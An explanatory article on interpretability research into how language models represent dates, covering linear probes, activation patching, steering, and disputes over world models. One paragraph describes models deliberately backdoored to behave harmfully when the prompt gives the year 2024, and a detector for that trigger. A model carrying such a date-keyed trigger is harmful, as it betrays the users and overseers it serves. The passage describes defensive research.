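# How language models represent time and dates internally, and how to test what those representations do

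## What it means for a language model to represent time

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating that step. Many of the questions people ask them involve dates, such as when a book came out, how old a politician is, or whether a law is in force. Researchers who study how these models represent time try to find out what information about dates the models contain, where in the computation it is, and whether the models' output depends on it.

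A language model has no clock. After training, its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) stop changing, and the computation runs the same way the next day as five years later. Any information the model has about time therefore comes from its training or from the text it is given. When an assistant gives today's date correctly, the surrounding software has put the date in that text, perhaps in a search result or in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's words. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites Llama 3, a model family from Meta, as one that receives the current date in its system prompt.

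### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A year can be split across tokens. For example, OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". The complete year is available only at the second token, which is why researchers usually measure a model's activations at the last token of a name or date.

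Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, the token's activation. In the Llama 2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that for layer number ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

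where h is the running activation, which researchers call the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and often supplies stored facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

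Because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers, information that layer 5 writes can still be there at layer 20 even if no later layer uses it. The shared list also lets an experimenter stop the computation partway, change some of the numbers and resume it.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. OLMo 2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a general web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. The training cutoff is the date after which there is little or no training data. Pre-training and post-training can have different cutoffs because the example answers may be newer than the web text.

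A model's training cutoff is the date of its newest data, but most of the text can be much older. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years in the phrase "In [year]" in samples of OLMo 2's pre-training data, which run to 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

### Four kinds of information in one prompt

A user might give this prompt to a model whose training data end in December 2023: "It is March 2031. How many years ago did Queen release 'Bohemian Rhapsody', and who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" Four pieces of temporal information are relevant to the answer.

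| Kind of information | Where it comes from | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a named person, work or event | Recall from training | 1975, which the prompt does not mention |
| Year written in the prompt | The text in front of the model | 2031 |
| Assumed present: the year the model treats as now | Training, unless the prompt overrides it | Perhaps 2023 |
| Period whose language and facts the weights reflect | The mix of dates in the training text | Up to 2023, much of it older |

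The model gets "56 years" by subtracting the 1975 it recalls from the 2031 written in the prompt, or "48 years" if it ignores that date and assumes the present is 2023. For the prime minister, it can only draw on the period covered by its weights. It will name Rishi Sunak if it reproduces the situation at its training cutoff, or one of his predecessors if older text dominates. A single reply could well use 2031 for the arithmetic and 2023 for the prime minister, and so contain both "56 years" and "Sunak".

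"Assumed" here describes a pattern in the model's output and implies nothing about belief. Researchers measure the assumed present either from the model's verb tenses or by asking it for the year, and the two measures can disagree.

The distinctions matter because the four do not always change together, as van Adrichem and colleagues found in several cases. When a prompt states the year, as in "In 1960 there", OLMo 2 continues with past-tense verbs for early years and switches to present and future forms for years near its training cutoff. The researchers then replaced the year with a named event, using 29 phrases for events between 2010 and 2028. One was "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. Past-tense verbs dominated across the whole range, even for future events, in both model sizes they tried and both before and after SFT. So the date of a named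 event does not affect verb tense in the same way as a written year. The reason is less clear. Only seven of the phrases concern events after 2023, and the models may have failed to recall those dates at all, or may have recalled them without any effect on the tense.

The same researchers also compared the present that a model assumes with the period its factual answers come from. They asked for the most recent holder or host in 18 recurring cases, such as the Nobel Peace Prize or the football World Cup, with three wordings each. The pre-trained OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff for 4 percent of the prompts and a real but older one for 81 percent; the rest were made up. Yet the verb tenses these models used implied a present within about a year of the cutoff. A plausible reason for the outdated answers is that text about earlier holders has had longer to accumulate.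 Stating a year in the system prompt readily changes the year a model gives when asked, but tends not to change its verb tenses.

### Three grades of evidence

"The model represents the date" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the date is *decodable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that this information is *causal*, meaning that changing it in the activations changes the output. The strongest is that it is *explanatory*, meaning that it accounts for something the model does in ordinary use, without any intervention.

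Decodability is the easiest to establish. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and news headlines through Llama 2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token. For each layer they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries that predicts the date:

predicted date = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on names they had not used to fit it. The probe recovered the dates, but they state that this does not imply that the model uses those dates.

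A probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. Barez and colleagues point out that the residual stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the target. For example, a probe for the year in which a historical figure died might be fairly accurate just by detecting that a name is Roman. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes can recover information that a model doesn't need, by training models on tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property such as tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both conditions.

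The gap persists even when a probe has found something real. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations down into 16,384 features. They ranked the features both by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting shared features reversed the model's answer for up to 27 percent of statements, against 6 percent for features that ranked high only in the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Deleting the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's output. This is one probe in one model, and it concerns truth rather than time, but the argument doesn't depend on the subject.

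Tokens can also affect a model's answer when a probe finds little information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for middle-layer tokens in image models that count objects. Exchanging these tokens changes the answer, although a probe reads the count from them poorly. The paper also reports final-layer tokens from which a probe reads the count accurately, although exchanging them no longer affects the answer. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks or ignores the information.

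An experimenter has to intervene to reach the causal grade. The standard method is activation patching, and *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. In one run, the model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". In another, it is given "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", the substituted activation carried location information that later layers used. The same design works for dates, with two prompts that differ only in the year.

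Other interventions remove or add information. To remove it, an experimenter takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the model's hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A change in the output is evidence that the direction matters. No change is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use that copy instead.

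An intervention can clearly change a model's output without showing how the model normally produces it. Gurnee and Tegmark held a single unit of Llama-2-7b at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences about when a famous work was written, and the predicted decade changed. The unit can evidently influence a date, but the experiment does not show what it contributes without intervention. Ordinary text is also unlikely to hold one unit at the same value on every token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that a model produces by itself, so a changed output may reflect a state that never occurs in use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) finds that a steering direction can produce the desired answer without recreating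 the activation from which the model would normally have computed it.

An explanatory claim therefore has to start from a behavior that occurs without any intervention, and then show that the proposed information is responsible for it. Removing the information should weaken the behavior (necessity), and supplying it where it is missing should produce the behavior (sufficiency). The test should also measure how much of the behavior the information explains. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of a set of requests when the prompt gives one year and 70 percent when it gives another. If patching the date's activations from the second condition into the first raises refusals to 61 percent, the patch has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 percent of the difference. Barez and colleagues caution that this ratio is unreliable when the original difference is close to zero, which is a concern for dates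 because their effects may be small. They also say that researchers can typically explain 60 to 80 percent of a behavior's variation with an isolated set of components, so a complete account is too much to expect.

Some purposes don't require the highest grade. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models deliberately made to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The detector was a single direction in the activations, and it ranked an input with the 2024 trigger above a normal one more than 99 percent of the time. Decodable information is enough for this kind of detection, but explaining why the model misbehaves when the year is 2024 would take more.

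### Which kind of information carries an effect

Suppose an assistant handles the same task differently when its prompt gives a different year, even though nobody has planted this behavior. The practical question is which of the four kinds of information produces this date-keyed shift, and each leads to different predictions.

A year written in the prompt may affect the model's behavior directly, for instance because certain digits accompanied certain kinds of text in training. The behavior can then change while the model's assumed present stays the same. If the year instead acts by changing the assumed present, the verb tenses or the year the model states should change along with the behavior, and changing the assumed present by other means should have the same effect. The year might also act by evoking an event from that year, in which case naming the event without the year should produce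 the same change. Finally, the year may pull the output toward the language and facts of a period. A model fine-tuned on text from that period should then show the change with no date in its prompt.

The answer matters most for a widely deployed model, because the software that serves it can put the same date into the prompts of all its copies. A change in behavior triggered by the date could then appear in every copy on the same day, whereas errors that depend on how a user words a request are scattered across conversations.

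## Reading the date of a person, work or event from activations

A prompt that asks how long ago Queen released "Bohemian Rhapsody" does not contain the year 1975. If the model has recalled the year by the end of the title, a linear probe may be able to read it from the activation at that point. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this with about 97,000 people, works and news headlines. Several later papers reuse their data to check or dispute their conclusions.

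### From a list of names to a score

The procedure starts with a list of names and their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three.

| Dataset | Entries | Date to predict | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Up to 350 of the most famous people per decade, by a rough measure |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | At least 5,000 Wikipedia page views in 2018–2020 |
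| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | Current-affairs desks, first ten pages, no question marks |

The filters matter because a probe can't find a date if the model never learned it or if the headline isn't about a particular event.

The next step is to run each name through the model separately and save the last token's residual stream at every layer. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so Gurnee and Tegmark added the creator, as in "Stephen King's It". For n names, each layer yields a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of values in each activation.

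The experimenter then sets some of the names aside for testing and fits a probe to the rest. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which looks for the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here A is the table of activations for one layer and y is the list of true dates. Aw is the list of predicted dates, so the first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second term is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ. The solution is

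w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). This formula leaves out the constant b in the probe. One can restore it by subtracting the training averages from the activations and dates before fitting, and adding the average date back afterward.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, which can use its thousands of weights to fit chance patterns in the training names. A larger λ reduces this overfitting by keeping the weights small, but if λ is too large, the probe predicts nearly the same date for every name. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predicted each training name's date with a probe fitted to all the other names, then kept the value that gave the smallest errors. A mathematical shortcut gives these predictions without thousands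 of separate fits.

The last step is to predict the dates of the test names and compute R². A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the fitted probe was

predicted year = 1970 + 10h₁ − 5h₂

The five songs below are invented, and none of them was in the training set.

| Song | h₁ | h₂ | Predicted | True | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
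| Paper Harbor | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1963 | 1955 | 8 | 64 |
| Nine Lamps | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1960 | 1965 | −5 | 25 |
| Slow Comet | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1981 | 1975 | 6 | 36 |
| Tin Orchard | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1981 | 1985 | −4 | 16 |
| Glass Weather | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1988 | 1995 | −7 | 49 |

The squared errors add up to 190. Someone who guessed the average year, 1975, for every song would have a total of 400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 1,000. So

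R² = 1 − 190/1,000 = 0.81

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and negative values mean worse. The probe in the example dates "Paper Harbor" later than "Nine Lamps", although "Paper Harbor" came out ten years earlier, so a fairly high R² doesn't guarantee that neighboring dates are in the right order.

R² also depends on how far apart the true dates are. If the five songs were a century apart instead of a decade, and the prediction errors stayed the same, the total squared error from guessing the average date would be 100,000 and R² would be 0.998.

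### Scores on Llama 2 and Pythia

Gurnee and Tegmark probed three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and six models from Pythia, a family built for research, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. Both families date from 2023. These are the R² values for Llama 2 at 60 percent of the way through the layers:

| Dataset | 7b | 13b | 70b | 70b, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
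| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rise steadily over the first half of the layers and then level off. Larger models do better, and Llama 2 does much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains that gap, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

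The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units, could have picked up dates that no weighted sum can read. It gained almost nothing, and on the 7b model's headlines it did clearly worse (0.467). A weighted sum is therefore enough to read the date, but this result leaves open what shape the dates form inside the model. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examines that shape by fitting a curve to Llama-2-7b's representations of 29,503 of the same songs, films and books.

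The R² values in the table's three rows are not comparable as measures of precision, because the datasets cover different spans of time. If the headlines were spread evenly over their eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would correspond to a typical error of about a year and a half. The errors are far larger for historical figures. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, refitted the probe for year of death on Llama-2-7b and obtained an R² of 0.78, close to the original 0.785, but half of the probe's predictions were off by more than 95 years.

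That rerun confirms the original result on the original model, but no one appears to have published a rerun of these probes on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest work on newer models is *The Other Mind* (2025), which fits linear probes to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but its inputs are pairs of written years and its probes predict the distance between them. Scores rose with size and training data within the 2023 models, so current models would probably score higher. It is unknown how much higher they would score or whether the dates would have the same structure.

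### Choosing the layer, token, prompt and split

Each step of the procedure involves a choice that can inflate the score or hide a date that is there.

At too early a layer, the activation contains little more than the last fragment of the name. Barenholtz probed layer 0, where the activation is just the stored vector for the last token, and got an R² of 0.31 for year of death in Llama-2-7b. Averaging the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in the name raised it to 0.52, so most of the remaining gap to 0.78 comes from what the layers compute. It is also a mistake to try every layer on the test names and report the best one, because its score is partly luck. Barenholtz held back a fifth of the training names to choose the layer, refitted the probe on all the training names, and used the test names only once.

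Researchers usually probe the last token of a name or year because either can span more than one token. In Pythia, 97 percent of the names that Barenholtz tested do. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better scores by adding a period and probing that instead. They suggest that the activation at a period contains a summary of the sentence it ends.

A probe can miss a date if it averages activations over the wrong tokens. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a probe for year of death on Wikipedia biographies, using ChronoGPT, a family of models trained only on text up to a fixed date. As a check, the experimenters wrote the year of death at the beginning of the text. When they averaged the last 16 activations of a 128-token passage, the probe did no better than it had without the year, because more than 100 tokens separated the year from those activations. They switched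 to averaging the first 16. Without the check, they might have concluded that the model lacked the information, when the problem was their choice of tokens.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text before the name. Asking for the date ("What was the release date of ...") made little or no difference, which suggests that the model recalls the date whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. Writing names in all capitals also lowered them somewhat, probably because it breaks familiar names into unfamiliar fragments. A good score for a bare name therefore doesn't ensure that the date is equally readable when the name appears in the middle of a long conversation, although ordinary text may well interfere less than random tokens do.

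The split between training and test names needs the most care. An artist's songs tend to come from the same few decades. If some of Queen's songs are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can learn to associate Queen with the 1970s and date the test songs without any information about the songs themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark prevent this by putting all of a creator's works on the same side of the split. But if the activations encode when an artist was active, the probe can still assign that period to all of that artist's works, even if none were in the training set. An overall R² cannot distinguish this from recall of each work's own date. One could test for it by checking whether the probe puts a single artist's works in the right order.

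### How much the name itself gives away

One of the headlines in the dataset reads "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". A reader could date it to the pandemic from its wording, without remembering the article. A probe can likewise predict dates from any wording whose use changes over time, including the names of historical figures, since the popularity of names changes too.

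Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. He counted the sequences of two to four letters in each name, title or headline, and trained predictors on those counts with no language model involved. The R² they reach is a floor, because a probe that scores no higher has not shown that the model adds anything to the spelling. Garg then computed what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes cover:

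share = (R² of the probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For songs, films and books in Llama-2-70b, this is (0.885 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.86.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Share covered, 7b | Share covered, 70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The shares are approximate. A better text-only predictor would raise the floor and lower the shares, while assuming that a perfect score is attainable makes them too low. They still change how the results rank. Historical figures and works have almost the same raw R² in the 7b model (0.785 and 0.788), but spelling accounts for most of the score for historical figures and very little of the score for works. Garg thinks the low floor for works may result from the split by creator, since spelling patterns learned from one artist's titles don't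 help with another's. The works are therefore the best evidence that the probe reads something the model has recalled. For headlines in the 7b model, the probe recovers little beyond what the wording alone predicts.

### A timeline assembled from separate features

Even if the model has recalled when a work appeared, it may not place works along a timeline. It might have a separate feature for each period, such as "is from the 1960s" and "is from the 1970s", with nothing to indicate which comes first. A probe could still predict dates by giving the first feature a weight of 1965 and the second a weight of 1975. The order of the decades would then come from the experimenter's labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves, using countries and latitudes as an example.

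We can't tell from R² whether the model represents dates more finely than by decade. Suppose the works were spread evenly over the seventy years from 1950 to 2020, and the model had seven perfect decade features and no finer information. The probe would predict the middle of the right decade every time, and its R² would be 1 − (10/70)² = 0.98, which is higher than any probe in the study achieved.

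Leaving a whole period, such as the 1970s, out of the probe's training set is a better test. If the model only has a separate feature for each decade, the probe can't learn what weight to give the "1970s" feature, so it should date works from that decade no better than chance. If the model has a timeline, the probe can learn the timeline's direction from the other decades and place the 1970s between the 1960s and the 1980s.

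Gurnee and Tegmark held out each century of historical figures, each decade of works and each year of headlines in turn, and measured the probe's proximity error. If the probe dates a 1965 book to 1970, this error is the fraction of all entities with predicted dates closer to 1965 than 1970 is. Zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. They also held out one type of entity at a time, for example fitting the probe without books and then testing it on books. The table gives average errors for Llama-2-70b.

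| Dataset | Period in training | Period held out | Type in training | Type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Holding out a period from the probe's training data barely affects the error, whereas for places, holding out a country more than doubled it, from 0.071 to 0.164. This counts against features that each cover exactly one decade or century, but it doesn't rule out overlapping features. A feature for the Cold War or for vinyl records would cover parts of several decades, so a probe could learn the feature's weight from the 1960s and 1980s and use it to date the 1970s. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such features could explain the result, and they call the test weak evidence.

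The entity-type test checks whether one direction works for all kinds of entity. It does for historical figures, but the evidence is weakest for works. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the predictions for a held-out type of work were still largely in the right order. They were probably all shifted earlier or later, because books, films and songs are not equally common in every decade. If so, one direction orders all three types by date, but the probe needs examples of each type to get the actual years right.

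A probe with thousands of weights has ample room to memorize, so they also tried much smaller probes, trained on only a few principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). As they added components, the predictions came into the right order well before the years were accurate. They conclude that time order is prominent enough to appear within the first dozen or so components, while converting it to calendar years takes more. Barenholtz found that 300 components gave an R² of 0.76 on year of death in Llama-2-7b, against 0.78 for the full activation. These results make memorization an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against the objection about separate features, because features for broad historical periods could also be prominent.

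Barenholtz held out longer periods, and the results look much worse at first. He divided the historical figures into five periods with about the same number of people, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth. Over all five periods, R² for Llama-2-7b fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The median errors show where the failure lies:

| Period held out | Median error in years, Llama-2-7b | Median error in years, word vectors |
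|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 | 644 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 | 174 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 | 156 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 | 183 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 | 398 |

The word vectors are averages of fixed lists of numbers for the words in a name, which the GloVe method computes from which words occur near each other. With ordinary random splits, the median error for Llama-2-7b is 101 years. The probe does nearly as well in the three middle periods, although an error of about a century is not very precise for a period a little over two centuries long. It fails at both ends, where it has to predict dates outside the range of its training data. Overlapping period features would cause this, since none of them indicates a date beyond the last period the probe has seen. A curved timeline would cause it too, because a weighted sum extends in a straight line.

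Barenholtz also argues that the model's advantage over word vectors consists mostly of putting people in the right century. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years of death is only 0.12 for Llama-2-7b. This sounds like evidence for century features, but a noisy timeline would give the same number. The death years cover almost 2,800 years, so differences between centuries make up 99.6 percent of their variation and differences within centuries only 0.4 percent. If a probe reads a single continuous timeline, with errors of about the same size everywhere and predictions that are neither stretched nor compressed beyond what its accuracy warrants, the correlation within centuries should be about

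r = √( 0.004R² / (0.004R² + 1 − R²) )

For Llama-2-7b (R² = 0.78), that comes to 0.12, which is what Barenholtz measured. For Pythia-2.8b (R² = 0.70) it gives 0.10, which he also measured, and for the GloVe word vectors (R² = 0.50) it gives 0.06, where he measured 0.05. So the low correlations follow from the overall accuracy of the probes and can't show which kind of structure the model has. He also found that R² falls to zero once he removes everything in the activations that century membership can predict, but this can't distinguish the two structures either, because both would lose nearly everything. A finer test would need entities from a short span with small errors. The songs, films and books would suit it, but Barenholtz did not analyze them.

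Another way around the objection is to give the method no dates, so that the labels can't supply the order. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) does this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Using only those lists, it orders a collection of speeches by date with a Kendall's τ of 0.87, where 1 would be the exact order and 0 no relation. But speeches contain far more period vocabulary than a name does, so the result doesn't carry over directly to names like "Cleopatra" or "Bohemian Rhapsody".

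### The dispute over "world models"

Much of the argument about Gurnee and Tegmark's paper concerns a phrase in its abstract. In an early version, quoted by Gary Marcus (2023) in *muddles about models*, they claimed that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the version on the paper's conference page, they still contrasted superficial statistics with "a world model" and reported evidence for the latter. In the later text, they claim only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They add that they conjecture, but do not show, that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model used for inference and prediction.

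Marcus accepts the measurements but disputes the interpretation. He argues that words for things that are close together in the world also tend to be close together in text, so we should expect a correlation with real positions, and that this correlation falls short of a model that supports reasoning. He adds that researchers had recovered rough maps from text with much simpler methods as early as 2009. In their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark say this earlier work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

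Barenholtz has since run the comparison on their own data. Word vectors reach an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the method. That is good for averages that ignore word order, but no better than Garg's spelling baseline. His stronger comparison uses one fixed vector for each person's Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. For the 63 percent of figures with such a vector, these vectors predict the year of death with an R² of 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7b, a difference within the margin of error.

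This shows that a date can be decoded just as accurately without any computation on the name. Barenholtz acknowledges that this is weaker evidence against the language model than it looks. The article vectors already identify the person, whereas the language model has to work out who is meant from the name, and the vectors are derived from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. He concludes only that decoding accuracy can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7b, so the comparison with the 70b model is still missing.

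"Statistics" and "a model of the world" may also be closer than the two sides of the dispute assume. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that a linear probe can read years from simple word vectors. They derive this from the fact that how often two years appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. That supports Marcus, since no deep network is necessary. But they explain that such structure is robust because time affects the frequencies of a great many words at once. When they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, the arrangement of the months in the word vectors survived. A system that learns only which words occur together can thus learn an order in time, because that order affects which words people write together.

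Researchers still disagree about whether models use the dates that probes can decode. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define a world model as an internal representation that allows a language model to understand and produce text consistent with how the world is. By that definition, the represented date must affect the model's output as well as be decodable. Marcus quotes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernie Davis for the maps in the paper, some of which put North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the model for the distance from one of those cities to a correctly placed one and checking whether the answer fits the misplaced position. He would bet heavily that it doesn't. The equivalent for dates is to find two people whose deaths the probe puts in the wrong order and ask the model which of them died first.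 If it answers correctly, it must have used information other than the date that the probe reads.

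## Finding the shape of the representation of years and months

To date "Bohemian Rhapsody", a model has to recall a year that isn't in the prompt. When the prompt contains "1975", we can instead study where the activation for that year lies relative to those for 1974, 1976 and 2025. The activations for years could lie on a straight line at equal intervals, on a compressed scale where the intervals shrink with distance from some year, or on a curve. Months and weekdays repeat, so their activations could form a circle.

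The shape matters when changing a date inside a model. If the years lie along a straight line, adding the same vector to any year's activation shifts it toward a later year. But if they lie along a curve, the vector that leads from 1910 to 1920 may move the activation for 1990 off the curve.

### How to test for each shape

The quickest test is a linear probe for the year, but a high R² does not show that the path is straight. Suppose a model placed the years 1900 to 1999 at equal intervals around a half circle, starting at the bottom and ending at the top. A probe that measures only the height of each point would reach an R² of 0.986 because height increases with every year, even though the path's last step points in the opposite direction to its first. A linear probe fits a full circle less well. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around one, the best linear readout of the month number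 has an R² of only 0.63, because December and January are neighbors on the circle but 11 apart in number.

The angles between steps are more informative. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a step as the difference between the average activations for two successive years:

s(y) = h(y + 1) − h(y)

The angle between one step and the next then follows from

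cos θ = s(y)·s(y + 1) / (‖s(y)‖ ‖s(y + 1)‖)

The angle between consecutive steps is always 0° on a straight line and 30° on a circle of twelve months. If the activations for successive years were unrelated, the angle would be about 120° rather than 90°, because the middle year enters the two steps with opposite signs. Noise therefore makes a straight path look jagged, so it helps to average each year's activation over several contexts first. Bhatia and colleagues also average all the steps to get the direction of the whole path. The years in between cancel out of this average, so it depends only on the first and last years and can't show how straight the path is.

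Experimenters can also measure the distance between the model's representations of each pair of years and check which formula best predicts those distances. Finally, they can plot the activations along their principal components, though a two-dimensional plot may mislead. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, plotted the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in two dimensions and saw a ring. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same data in three dimensions and saw a winding, open curve.

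### Separating time from digits

A written year is also a string of digits, and years with similar digits are not always close in time. For example, 1999 and 2000 are one year apart but differ in all four digits, while 1925 and 2025 are a century apart and differ in only two. If a model treats two years as similar, an experimenter has to find out whether that is because they are close in time or because their digits are similar.

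For *The Other Mind*, researchers asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million ratings per model. In a control task they replaced the word "year" in the prompt with "number". They then compared the ratings with three candidate distances between years i and j:

- Logarithmic: |log i − log j|
- Digit-edit (Levenshtein distance): the number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn i into j
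- Distance from a reference year R: |log|R − i| − log|R − j|| if both years are on the same side of R, and the sum of the two logarithms if they are on opposite sides

The last formula makes a year's difference count for more near R than far from it. This follows the Weber–Fechner law of human perception, by which the same difference is harder to notice between large quantities than between small ones. The researchers set R to 2025. With natural logarithms, the distances for some pairs are:

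| Pair | Years apart | Logarithmic | Digit edits | From reference 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600, 1601 | 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1999, 2000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.039 |
| 2020, 2021 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.223 |
| 1924, 2024 | 100 | 0.051 | 2 | 4.6 |

The logarithmic distance barely differs from a plain count of years here, because one year near 1525 counts for only about 1.7 times as much as one near 2524. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one that starts at year zero.

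These are the R² values with which each distance predicts the year ratings of the eight larger models:

| Model | Logarithmic | Digit edits | From reference 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
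| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The reference-year distance fits best for five of the eight, sometimes by very little. The researchers conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point near the present and compress time on either side of it.

The fit is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The reference-year distance averages about 10 for two years on opposite sides of 2025 and about 1 for two years on the same side. This contrast alone accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in the distance over the range tested. A good fit therefore mostly shows that a model rates years on opposite sides of 2025 as dissimilar, and is little evidence of compression. It also doesn't show that the boundary is at 2025, because a boundary at 2000, where the first digit changes, would sort 95 percent of the pairs the same way. The control task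 helps to some extent, since the logarithmic distance fitted best for nine of the twelve models when the prompt said "number". Digits alone can't explain that change. But GPT-4o's number ratings also fitted the reference-year distance best, even though the present year should be irrelevant to numbers.

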